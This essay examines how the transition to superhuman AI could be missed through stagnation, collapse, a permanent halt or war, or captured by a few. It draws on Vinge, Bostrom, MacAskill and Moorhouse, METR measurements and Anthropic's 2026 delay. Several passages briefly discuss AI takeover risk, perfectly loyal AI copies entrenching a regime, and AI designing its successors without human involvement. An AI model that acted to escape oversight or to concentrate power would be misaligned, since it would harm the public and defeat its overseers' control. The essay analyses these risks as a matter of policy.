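# How a technological Singularity could be missed, or captured by a few

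## What a Singularity is, and what it means to miss or capture one

The technological Singularity is the point at which technology creates minds that surpass humans in every intellectual respect, after which change becomes very fast and hard to foresee. Those minds might be computers, or people whose intelligence technology has raised. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known statement in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). Much of the worry about the Singularity concerns machines that turn on the people who built them. But the Singularity could also be missed, never arriving because research stalls or a war destroys the industry it depends on. Or it could be captured, leaving nearly everything in the hands of a few.

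### Three claims under one name

Vinge gave his shortest definition in a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). He thought it plausible that people would fairly soon "create (or become) creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". He wrote that events after that are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

This claim is about minds and doesn't mention computers or economic growth. In 1993 Vinge had listed four routes to superhuman minds: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his idea from that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s had talked of ever-accelerating progress that seemed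 to approach a singularity in human history. Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, only faster. He thought that without superhuman minds, ordinary progress would yield "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

People often pair Vinge's claim with a second one, that AI will improve AI. This idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

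AI that speeds up AI research would not necessarily set off a self-accelerating loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the photocopier. The first successful office copier, in 1959, sped up research everywhere, including Xerox's own research on photocopiers, but the feedback died out almost at once. Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much further improvement each round of improvement produces. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let *r* be the number of times software performance doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Better software also does more research per month, so each doubling of performance takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. If *r*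 is one half, the second takes two years and the third takes four. Progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse read the evidence from several kinds of software as mostly favourable to acceleration, but they put the chance of a self-accelerating loop at only about even.

Another claim is that growth will be superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate will keep rising. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort AI could supply grows at least 25-fold. They base that estimate on a tenfold yearly gain from better training multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain from more chips. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort should rise sharply, and they think a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not. To convey the pace, they imagine the years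 from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. Industrial growth would then accelerate too, as robots built factories that make more robots.

The argument is weakest where it moves from faster thinking to physical results, because thinking faster does not speed up drug trials or particle accelerators. The paper allows for this by requiring ten times more research effort than its simplest model does, and still finds more than enough effort available. But the size of that allowance is an assumption, and the model lets extra thought make up for missing laboratories without limit. If some experiments can't be sped up, the model overestimates how much progress extra thought can produce.

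One of these claims can be true without the others. Machines that only match human workers could set off an industrial boom without any superhuman mind, and a superhuman mind could improve itself slowly. It therefore matters which claim people mean when they use the word. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied, in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), that today's models cannot make themselves smarter because their internal parameters stay fixed after training. That is true of a single model, but AI could still improve AI, because a model can write the code and run the experiments that produce its successor.

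### Missed, captured or shared

The Singularity is a point in time, and the transition is the period around it, from roughly human-level AI to a world economy run mainly by machines. The transition could end in several ways, three of which we name below.

A transition is missed if it never happens or is delayed for centuries. For example, a nuclear war might destroy the chip factories and the industries that could rebuild them. A five-year pause for safety testing would not count as a miss.

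In a capture, the transition happens but a minority holds nearly all the power or nearly all the gains. For example, a president would capture the transition by replacing the army with robots that obey only the president and then permanently cancelling elections.

A shared-gains outcome is one in which nearly everyone becomes much better off and keeps a say in what happens next. For example, every adult could receive a generous income funded by what machines produce, and voters could still change the rules.

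Both halves of that last definition matter. If a ruler gave every subject the living standard of a present-day millionaire but no vote, it would still be a capture, because the subjects would stay rich only as long as the ruler chose. Many cases will be less clear-cut than the examples. A left-behind population, meaning people who take no part in the transition or join it much later than the leaders, could exist in a world where no one has seized anything.

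### Catastrophes short of extinction

In a 2013 article in the journal *Global Policy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a missed transition can be a disaster even if people carry on much as they do now. He used the term existential catastrophe for extinction and for anything else that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. His benchmark was technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly have. Besides extinction, he described three ways to fall short of it.

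Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Progress might level off, civilisation might collapse and never recover, or it might recover and collapse repeatedly, without end. This category includes the futures without a Singularity that Vinge sketched in 2007, and a war over AI from which industry never recovers. A delay of three hundred years would be a missed transition and an enormous loss to everyone who lived through it, but Bostrom would not count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity eventually reached maturity.

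Flawed realisation means humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably bad. Most captures would count if nobody could undo them: a coup by the people who control the leading AI, rule by an enhanced minority, one country's permanent dominance, or an economy whose owners no longer need anyone else.

Subsequent ruination means humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later wrecks them. A shared-gains outcome could end this way if the institutions that divide the gains last fifty years and a faction then permanently dismantles them.

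Two of the scenarios fit poorly into Bostrom's scheme. If poor countries automate decades after rich ones, or if richer societies strip land and minerals from people who get little in return, hundreds of millions could suffer while humanity as a whole keeps its potential. The scheme was not designed to cover that kind of loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a broader category, the "grand challenge", which includes any development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. For example, a regime permanently seizing 1% of all resources would count.

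Vinge wrote in 1993 that people living on a technological plateau would probably see it as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress. Whether such a plateau is a catastrophe depends on how much one values what those people would never achieve. Someone who cares mainly about the welfare of existing people may fear capture much more than stagnation.

### Why a short lead might last

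In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. His term "singleton" means a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no rival able to threaten it. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democratic world government, and it may never form if the holder of a decisive strategic advantage declines to use it. "Lock-in" is a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse.

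History gives some reason to doubt that short leads matter so much. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but it did not gain control of the world in that time. Rivals copy, steal or reinvent the leader's technology. Anyone who claims that a short lead in AI would matter more needs to explain why rivals could not catch up in the same way.

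Superexponential growth widens the gap between a leading economy and one that follows the same path. Under exponential growth, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, growth is superexponential and the follower is one time-step behind the leader. The leader's economy is about 20 times the size of the follower's at one date and about 150 times at the next.

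A leader can also use a temporary advantage to acquire resources that it keeps after the advantage is gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention solar farms on the high seas, exclusive deals for power-generation sites, and above all space, since the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. They compare this to Russia, which enlarged its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still draws power from that land long after losing its technological edge.

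AI could also make dictatorships more durable, because a ruler with loyal machines would not depend on soldiers and officials who can desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never declines. If the regime governed the whole world, no outside competitor would be left to bring it down.

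These arguments work only if the lead lasts long enough to be used, and physical construction is slow. By the authors' own figures, a power plant or advanced factory takes one to three years to build, and automated factories that put three-quarters of their output into making more factories would double in number about every two and a half years. A software lead of a few months looks short by comparison. It becomes decisive only if rivals cannot copy the leader's AI, or if the leader can gain power faster than by building things, such as by taking over an army that is already automated. The toy example does not include copying.

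### Where AI stands in December 2026

People now discuss these scenarios as near-term because AI has advanced so fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a November update that added much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are still rising fast and are getting harder to measure. Models do less well where success takes judgment. Newsroom America reports that when models designed evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. AI is also speeding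 up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the one who had expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

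The trend in METR's task lengths looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The lengths themselves are less certain, because a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's work with records of real use inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. This gap is a reason not to treat METR's task lengths as a measure of the everyday work that a model can do unaided.

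The finding about Anthropic is harder to check, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already holds everything back, but a shortage could still do so later.

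Unless stated otherwise, the scenarios below assume that AI does what its controllers want. This is a simplifying assumption rather than a prediction. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like many of the researchers they cite, regard AI takeover as a major risk, but they reject the common view that everything depends on avoiding it. A perfectly obedient AI would obey a dictator as readily as a parliament.

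## Vernor Vinge's scenarios in which the Singularity never comes

Vinge expected a Singularity, but in February 2007 he gave a talk about what might happen without one. The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco group that encourages people to think on a scale of thousands of years, hosted the talk. Vinge said that a Singularity makes such thinking impractical because nobody can foresee what comes after it, but that planning more than fifty years ahead could be very useful if the Singularity never came. He offered one plausible reason it might never happen and described three futures that might follow.

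### The Age of Failed Dreams

In Vinge's scenario, the failure begins with software. Engineers had for decades doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but he supposed that programmers would never learn to turn that computing power into a mind. Their projects fail more and more spectacularly, until some go so wrong that they have to be abandoned. Automation fails too. Human air traffic controllers occasionally steer two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.

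Hardware progress then stalls too, because customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can exploit. Manufacturers cut back, and Moore's law ends even though engineers may not have hit a physical barrier. Materials research slows, partly because it depended on each new generation of computers. Data storage keeps improving the longest because its structures are simple and regular. People end up with superb entertainment and huge databases, but no software that can make proper use of the data.

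Vinge called the early years of this stagnation the Age of Failed Dreams. He pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, still asking where the Singularity was. He also saw some comfort in slower progress, because people might begin to catch up with what was already known. He quoted "Edelson's Law", a half-serious rule that the number of important insights nobody is having grows exponentially, because knowledge piles up faster than human minds can absorb it.

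Vinge (2005) presented an earlier version of the scenario in a talk for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. To explain why software might lag, he proposed a counterpoint to Moore's law, in which the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then improve software by the same fixed amount, so ten doublings would make the hardware about a thousand times as powerful but the software only ten steps better. Progress would continue as long as somebody paid for the next doubling, but each step would take twice as much computing power as the last.

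### Three futures without a Singularity

Vinge named his bleakest scenario A Return to MADness, after mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers deter each other because each can destroy the other. He thought people in 2007 feared nuclear terrorism and had forgotten how dangerous the years from 1970 to 1990 were, when countries might have used tens of thousands of warheads within days. In this scenario, environmental stress pushes countries back into that confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" they fight. Stewart Brand, who questioned Vinge after the talk, wrote in a summary that the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and then dwindle to extinction. Vinge's slides are less definite. He was sceptical of the 1980s claims about nuclear winter, though he knew of no other threat "where our genius is so explicitly aimed at our own destruction".

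In the Golden Age scenario, population falls gently to about three billion and everyone comes to have a high standard of living. Vinge was hopeful because of education, the internet, and how quickly people start to behave wisely when they have hope and good information. He also wanted research into longer, healthier lives, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a selfish reason to care what the world will be like then. Humanity would have thousands of years to work through the backlog of missed insights. Even in this scenario, he expected people to become something greater eventually, perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years, so the transition is missed in the sense that it is delayed for a very long time.

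In Vinge's Wheel of Time scenario, civilisation goes through repeated disasters and recoveries. Vinge reasoned that even the best planners can't prevent megadisasters for ever, and that sooner or later one makes civilisation collapse or suffer a setback. The heroes of this future are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost tools from the ruins. He admitted that nobody knows how severe such disasters would be or how long their effects would last, except that the worst could kill everyone. He proposed self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth, so that a disaster on one planet would not end every human society. He urged governments to make launches at least ten times cheaper before they spent more on sending people into space.

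Vinge gave no probabilities. On his slides he called The Wheel of Time "much more plausible" than The Golden Age, and Brand reported that Vinge thought it the most probable of the three scenarios. Vinge still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. Brand's summary makes this claim stronger by leaving out the word "non-catastrophic". Vinge did not say that the Singularity was more likely than a catastrophe.

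### The software premise in 2026

Vinge listed symptoms that people could watch for, so his premise can be tested, and it does badly. One symptom was that creating software would still require software engineering. Developers now train the leading AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, and for years more computing power has produced more capable systems. In his 2005 talk Vinge had listed "programming as an exercise in training/teaching" among the signs that a Singularity was near. By his own criteria, 2026 looks more like the approach to a Singularity than like the Age of Failed Dreams.

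The rest of his causal chain has also been reversed, as better software has raised demand for chips and progress has sped up. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in saying so, but METR's measurements also suggest this.

His logarithmic rule is harder to refute, because it depends on how one measures what software achieves. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds three points to a model's score on some test and also doubles the length of the tasks it can finish. The rule then holds for the score but fails completely for task length, which grows in proportion to computing power. The rule also doesn't establish whether the next doubling is worth its price, which is what matters for the economy.

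One part of the scenario could therefore still happen. Models still do worst where success takes judgment, so customers might earn too little from AI to pay for the data centres. Investors would then withdraw and chip manufacturers would cut back, much as Vinge described. But this would probably delay the transition by years or decades. Vinge's stagnation lasts because nobody knows how to write the software. After an investment crash, the methods would still be in thousands of published papers, and anyone with money could take them up again. Humanity would be more likely to miss the transition for centuries if it lost the ability to build AI or decided not to build it.

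### Whether a fallen civilisation could try again

Vinge's Wheel of Time scenario is possible only if civilisations that fall can rise again. The British astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), quoted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*, that ours could not. He was answering the idea that some other species would take over if humans failed. Hoyle thought every planet gets "one chance, and one chance only", because industry needs coal, oil and high-grade metal ores. He said that humans had used these up or soon would, and that no species could get from primitive conditions to high technology without them.

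Hoyle's conclusion depends on a species starting from "primitive conditions". A new species that evolves millions of years from now would start that way, but human survivors of a collapse would start with ruins, tools, crops, livestock and books.

Survivors would also have metal. Mining moves copper and iron from the ground into cities, where wire and girders hold the metal in purer form than any ore. Even rusted steel would be a source of iron, since rust is iron oxide, like most iron ore. Hoyle was probably wrong about metals, at least for survivors living near former cities.

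His argument about fuel was stronger, because nobody can salvage burned coal. Some coal remains near the surface, but miners took the easiest seams first. The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell considered the alternatives in an essay for *Aeon* magazine, extracted in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015). He pictured a society that connects generators to simple windmills and waterwheels, then builds hydroelectric dams and runs electric trains and trams, largely bypassing the combustion engine.

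Electricity can drive machinery, but early industry also needs great heat to make iron, cement and glass. Dartnell proposed charcoal, according to *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, and pointed to Brazil, where blast furnaces already run on it. Growing trees for charcoal takes land that people also want for food, so he thought this would work only for a small world population. Solar cells would be too hard to make in the early stages.

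These replies show that survivors could probably regain something like the industry of the early twentieth century, but not that they could regain AI. Advanced chips come from factories that depend on thousands of specialised suppliers, and a small population living on charcoal could support few of those. In 2005, under the title "The Machines Stop", Vinge worried about dependence on chips. Almost everything now contains semiconductors, many of them nearly identical, so a single cause could disable them all at once. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who build equipment without semiconductors, because they might "save civilization" even if they saved few lives directly.

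The evidence on how long recovery takes comes from much simpler societies. Riris and colleagues (2024), in *Nature*, used radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies to trace how populations rose and fell over 30,000 years. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, though one lasted about 2,000. Populations that had suffered frequent setbacks recovered faster, which is discouraging for a global civilisation that has never had to recover from one. Wand and Hoyer (2024), using a large database of past societies, found that regions typically took about 2,500 years to develop from simple farming societies into complex pre-industrial ones.

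Surviving knowledge could greatly shorten these times. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in roughly fifty years, with the help of technology that other countries had already invented. After a worldwide collapse there would be no industrial country to buy machines from, but survivors with a good library would at least know that electric motors work and roughly how to build one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the length of a collapse from whether people can recover from it, and argues that two catastrophes with similar losses can have very different outcomes if only one of them leaves knowledge, coordination and the capacity to rebuild.

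*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) contains the most explicit recent model of a Wheel of Time. It simulates ten imagined futures over 1,000 years. In each, technology starts at 1 and rises by a fixed amount a year while resources shrink. When the resources run out or a random disaster strikes, civilisation collapses and keeps only a fraction of its technology. After a dormant period, it regains a fraction of its original resources and starts again.

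Two of their futures, calculated here without the random disasters, show how the cycle behaves. In Wild West, society starts with 700 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year, so it lasts about 467 years and technology reaches 2.2. The collapse leaves 30% of that, or 0.66. After 70 dormant years, only a tenth of the resources return. They last 47 years, and the next collapse reduces technology to 0.24. In Ouroboros, people keep 60% of their technology and regain 35% of their resources after each collapse. The first collapse comes after 615 years and leaves technology at 1.15, still above where it began. The second, around the year 900, leaves it at 0.89.

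Blanco and colleagues found that the results depended most on how fast people use up resources and what fraction they regain after a collapse. Civilisation was active between 38% and 100% of the time. But they chose the values by reasoning about types of government, and they state that the numbers do not come from observation. Their model also cannot test Hoyle's claim, because they assume that every dormant period ends on schedule. It is more useful as a warning about Vinge's metaphor of a wheel, which returns to where it started. In both of these futures, each attempt begins with less than the last. If that is realistic, a civilisation has several chances but not an unlimited number, and the early ones are much better than the later ones.

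### An AI disaster followed by a permanent halt

Vinge's list leaves out a simpler way to miss the Singularity, in which people deliberately stop developing AI and never start again. Suppose an AI system, or somebody using one, kills several million people. Frightened governments ban further development until it is safe. Nobody can prove it is safe, because that would require building the systems the ban forbids. Inspectors, laws and careers grow up around the ban, and a generation later hardly anyone in office remembers it as temporary.

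In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives two reasons why a short pause might become a "de facto permaban". First, leaders could keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who sincerely intends to go in but never this minute. Second, even leaders with no weakness of will could keep delaying if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Waiting a few more decades suits them, and by the time those decades have passed, a new group with the same interests has replaced them.

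Bostrom acknowledges that competition normally prevents endless postponement. If one company pauses alone, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government can hold out longer, and a strictly enforced worldwide ban could last indefinitely because no one could continue the work anywhere. He expects a moratorium that officials design for technical reasons to be easier to lift than one that grows out of mass hostility to the idea of superintelligence. A disaster would tend to produce the second kind.

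Nuclear power is the obvious precedent. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, and a tsunami wrecked the plant at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany shut eight reactors soon after Fukushima and its last three in 2023. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at around 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. Many people in the 1950s expected nuclear power to dominate the century, but it became a minor source of energy, in large part because of fear.

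But the accidents never stopped nuclear power worldwide. France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, China has built dozens, and Japan began restarting its own in 2015. Fear was also only one cause of the slowdown. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, because construction costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

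Nuclear power differs from AI in other ways, most of which make a permanent halt to AI less likely. Countries that gave up reactors could burn coal and gas instead, so their voters hardly noticed the loss. A machine that can do the work of the best scientists has no such substitute. Reactors are also large, slow to build and easy to see, as are the biggest AI data centres. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller facilities. Bostrom warns that a ban might hold only until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could control it.

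Military rivalry further weakens the comparison. Italy could close its nuclear power stations without worrying that neighbours who kept theirs would gain a military advantage. None of the three accidents led a nuclear-armed country to give up its weapons, and governments may well see advanced AI as more like a weapon than a power station.

A lasting halt would therefore be hard to achieve. The disaster would have to frighten every major power at about the same time, and they would have to control chips and research as well as finished models. An authority strong enough to enforce such a ban for centuries would also be dangerous, because it could use its power for many other purposes. Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the possible drawbacks. If a world government forbade everyone else to build advanced AI and secretly kept its own, it would have captured the transition instead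 of preventing it.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

A small deliberate delay has already begun. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay is mainly meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

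He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He proposed a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the law. The wait is meant to keep AI from designing its successors without human involvement. Amodei says AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

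In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would do more if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

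Some readers doubted that the six-week delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this. Even if the delay was real, it is far too short to count as a missed transition. Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build it safely.

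### The cost of waiting and the case for halting

Bostrom's paper contains the most developed argument that waiting too long would itself be a disaster. He thinks building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette, a common comparison, than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine changes radically. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, and a permanent halt would give up that chance for everybody.

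He begins with the average person today, who has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds when *x* is below about 97%. On this measure, even someone who thought disaster very likely would choose to launch rather than never launch.

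The real choice also includes waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be today's yearly death rate of 1/40, *m*₁ the rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch, *p* the risk of catastrophe now, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Bostrom shows that the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, people should wait for as long as another year removes more risk from AI than it adds in deaths from everything else.

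If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about seven years, and the risk at launch is still nearly 10%. If safety work removes 90% a year, the best delay is less than two years. If it removes only 2% a year, launching at once is best under the formula, because waiting reduces the risk too little. Bostrom then adds many complications, such as a preference for benefits that come sooner and a reluctance to gamble with one's life. Long delays remain optimal only when the initial risk is very high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow.

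He does see great value in a well-timed pause. Researchers can learn most about an AI system's safety once they can study the system itself, so he would move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also argues that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from speed, since they have less to lose and less time to wait, while a long halt suits people who are young and comfortable.

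The 97% figure assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If superintelligence gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and left everybody else with 40, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the acceptable risk would fall to 77%. If only one person in a hundred benefited, it would fall to about 25%. Bostrom sets aside the question of how countries and companies would divide the benefits, so his case for speed applies to a future in which the gains are shared. It gives most people much less reason to hurry towards one in which a few capture them. The simple calculation also gives the same answer for a gamble that everyone survives or loses together as for a plan that is certain to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest, which most people would find monstrous.

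Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk as well, but left it for future work. The omission matters a great deal. Suppose humanity could otherwise last another million years, and each year counts equally. A ten-year delay loses one part in 100,000 of that future, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be justified when they make survival more likely.

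The other half of the case for halting is that nobody knows much about controlling superintelligence. This part of the argument drops the assumption that AI does what its controllers want. Lifland thinks that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, and that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so it can't gain the time by slowing down alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing. An unnecessary halt is a safer mistake than an extinction because governments can reverse it.

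Bostrom would reply that an early halt uses up the time when it is least useful, before anyone has the system that most needs studying. Lifland's side can answer that once such a system exists, competition may leave only weeks to study it, and that a political agreement takes years to build. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about when to halt. Bostrom's formula shows how much the answer depends on the speed of safety research at each stage, which nobody has measured.

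Neither side wants the halt to be permanent. The AI Futures Project's proposal of July 2026 would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a global ban of unlimited length, but Bostrom notes that both apparently still favour building superintelligence eventually. The million-year calculation justifies waiting ten years, or even a hundred, but counts heavily against waiting forever. Advocates of a halt therefore have as much reason as Bostrom to specify in any treaty what evidence would be enough to end the halt, and to do so before a disaster makes calm discussion impossible.

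## A war over advanced AI

Competition between countries makes a lasting halt to AI difficult and could also lead to war. A country that expects to lose the race for superintelligence might attack the leader while it still can. Such a war could prevent the transition to superintelligence, delay it, or leave the winner in control of it.

### Why a country might strike first

War destroys so much that two countries able to foresee its result would usually both gain by agreeing to that result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational governments fight anyway. They may hide how strong they are, the thing they want may be impossible to divide, or they may be unable to trust each other's promises. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) applied Fearon's account, arguing that a period of very fast AI progress would make secrets more valuable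 and promises less reliable.

An example with invented numbers shows why the promises matter. Suppose two countries, Leader and Rival, have 100 points of long-term wealth and influence to divide. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning all 100 points and would lose 20 points from the fighting, win or lose. Each could therefore expect 50 − 20 = 30 points from war, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 60 for Leader and 40 for Rival.

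Now suppose Leader will have superintelligence next year. It would then win a war 95% of the time and lose only 5 points in the fighting, so war would be worth 90 points to Leader, and Rival could expect to keep 10 at most. Fighting today is worth 30 to Rival, so Rival attacks. Both end up worse off than under the 60–40 split. Leader would gladly promise to respect that split, but next year nobody could stop it from breaking the promise and taking 90.

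If a nuclear war would take 70 points from each side, fighting today is worth −20 to Rival, which would rather wait and settle for 10. But Rival could also hack or bomb Leader's data centres and hope the fighting stops there. Suppose this preserves the 60–40 split unless it escalates to nuclear war. Rival then does better by attacking than by waiting as long as the chance of escalation is below 50%, so a government that would never choose a nuclear war might still run a very large risk of one.

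The obvious remedy is to give Rival something Leader can't take back. Cotton-Barratt recommends early agreements to share power over AI as well as its benefits, since many people and institutions value power for its own sake and might not settle for material gains alone. He also thinks a persistent slowdown of AI would help, but that a temporary pause could backfire if somebody works in secret or if progress is more explosive afterwards.

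Leaders may also blunder into war when a peaceful settlement is possible. Cotton-Barratt thinks this risk is probably easier to reduce than the risk that no such settlement is possible, because better analysis and clearer communication would help. Having to decide quickly would increase the risk of a blunder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban Missile Crisis and wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

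### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

The example assumes that superintelligence would let Leader win without suffering much damage. Fearon himself doubts this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To escape nuclear retaliation, Leader would have to destroy all of Rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

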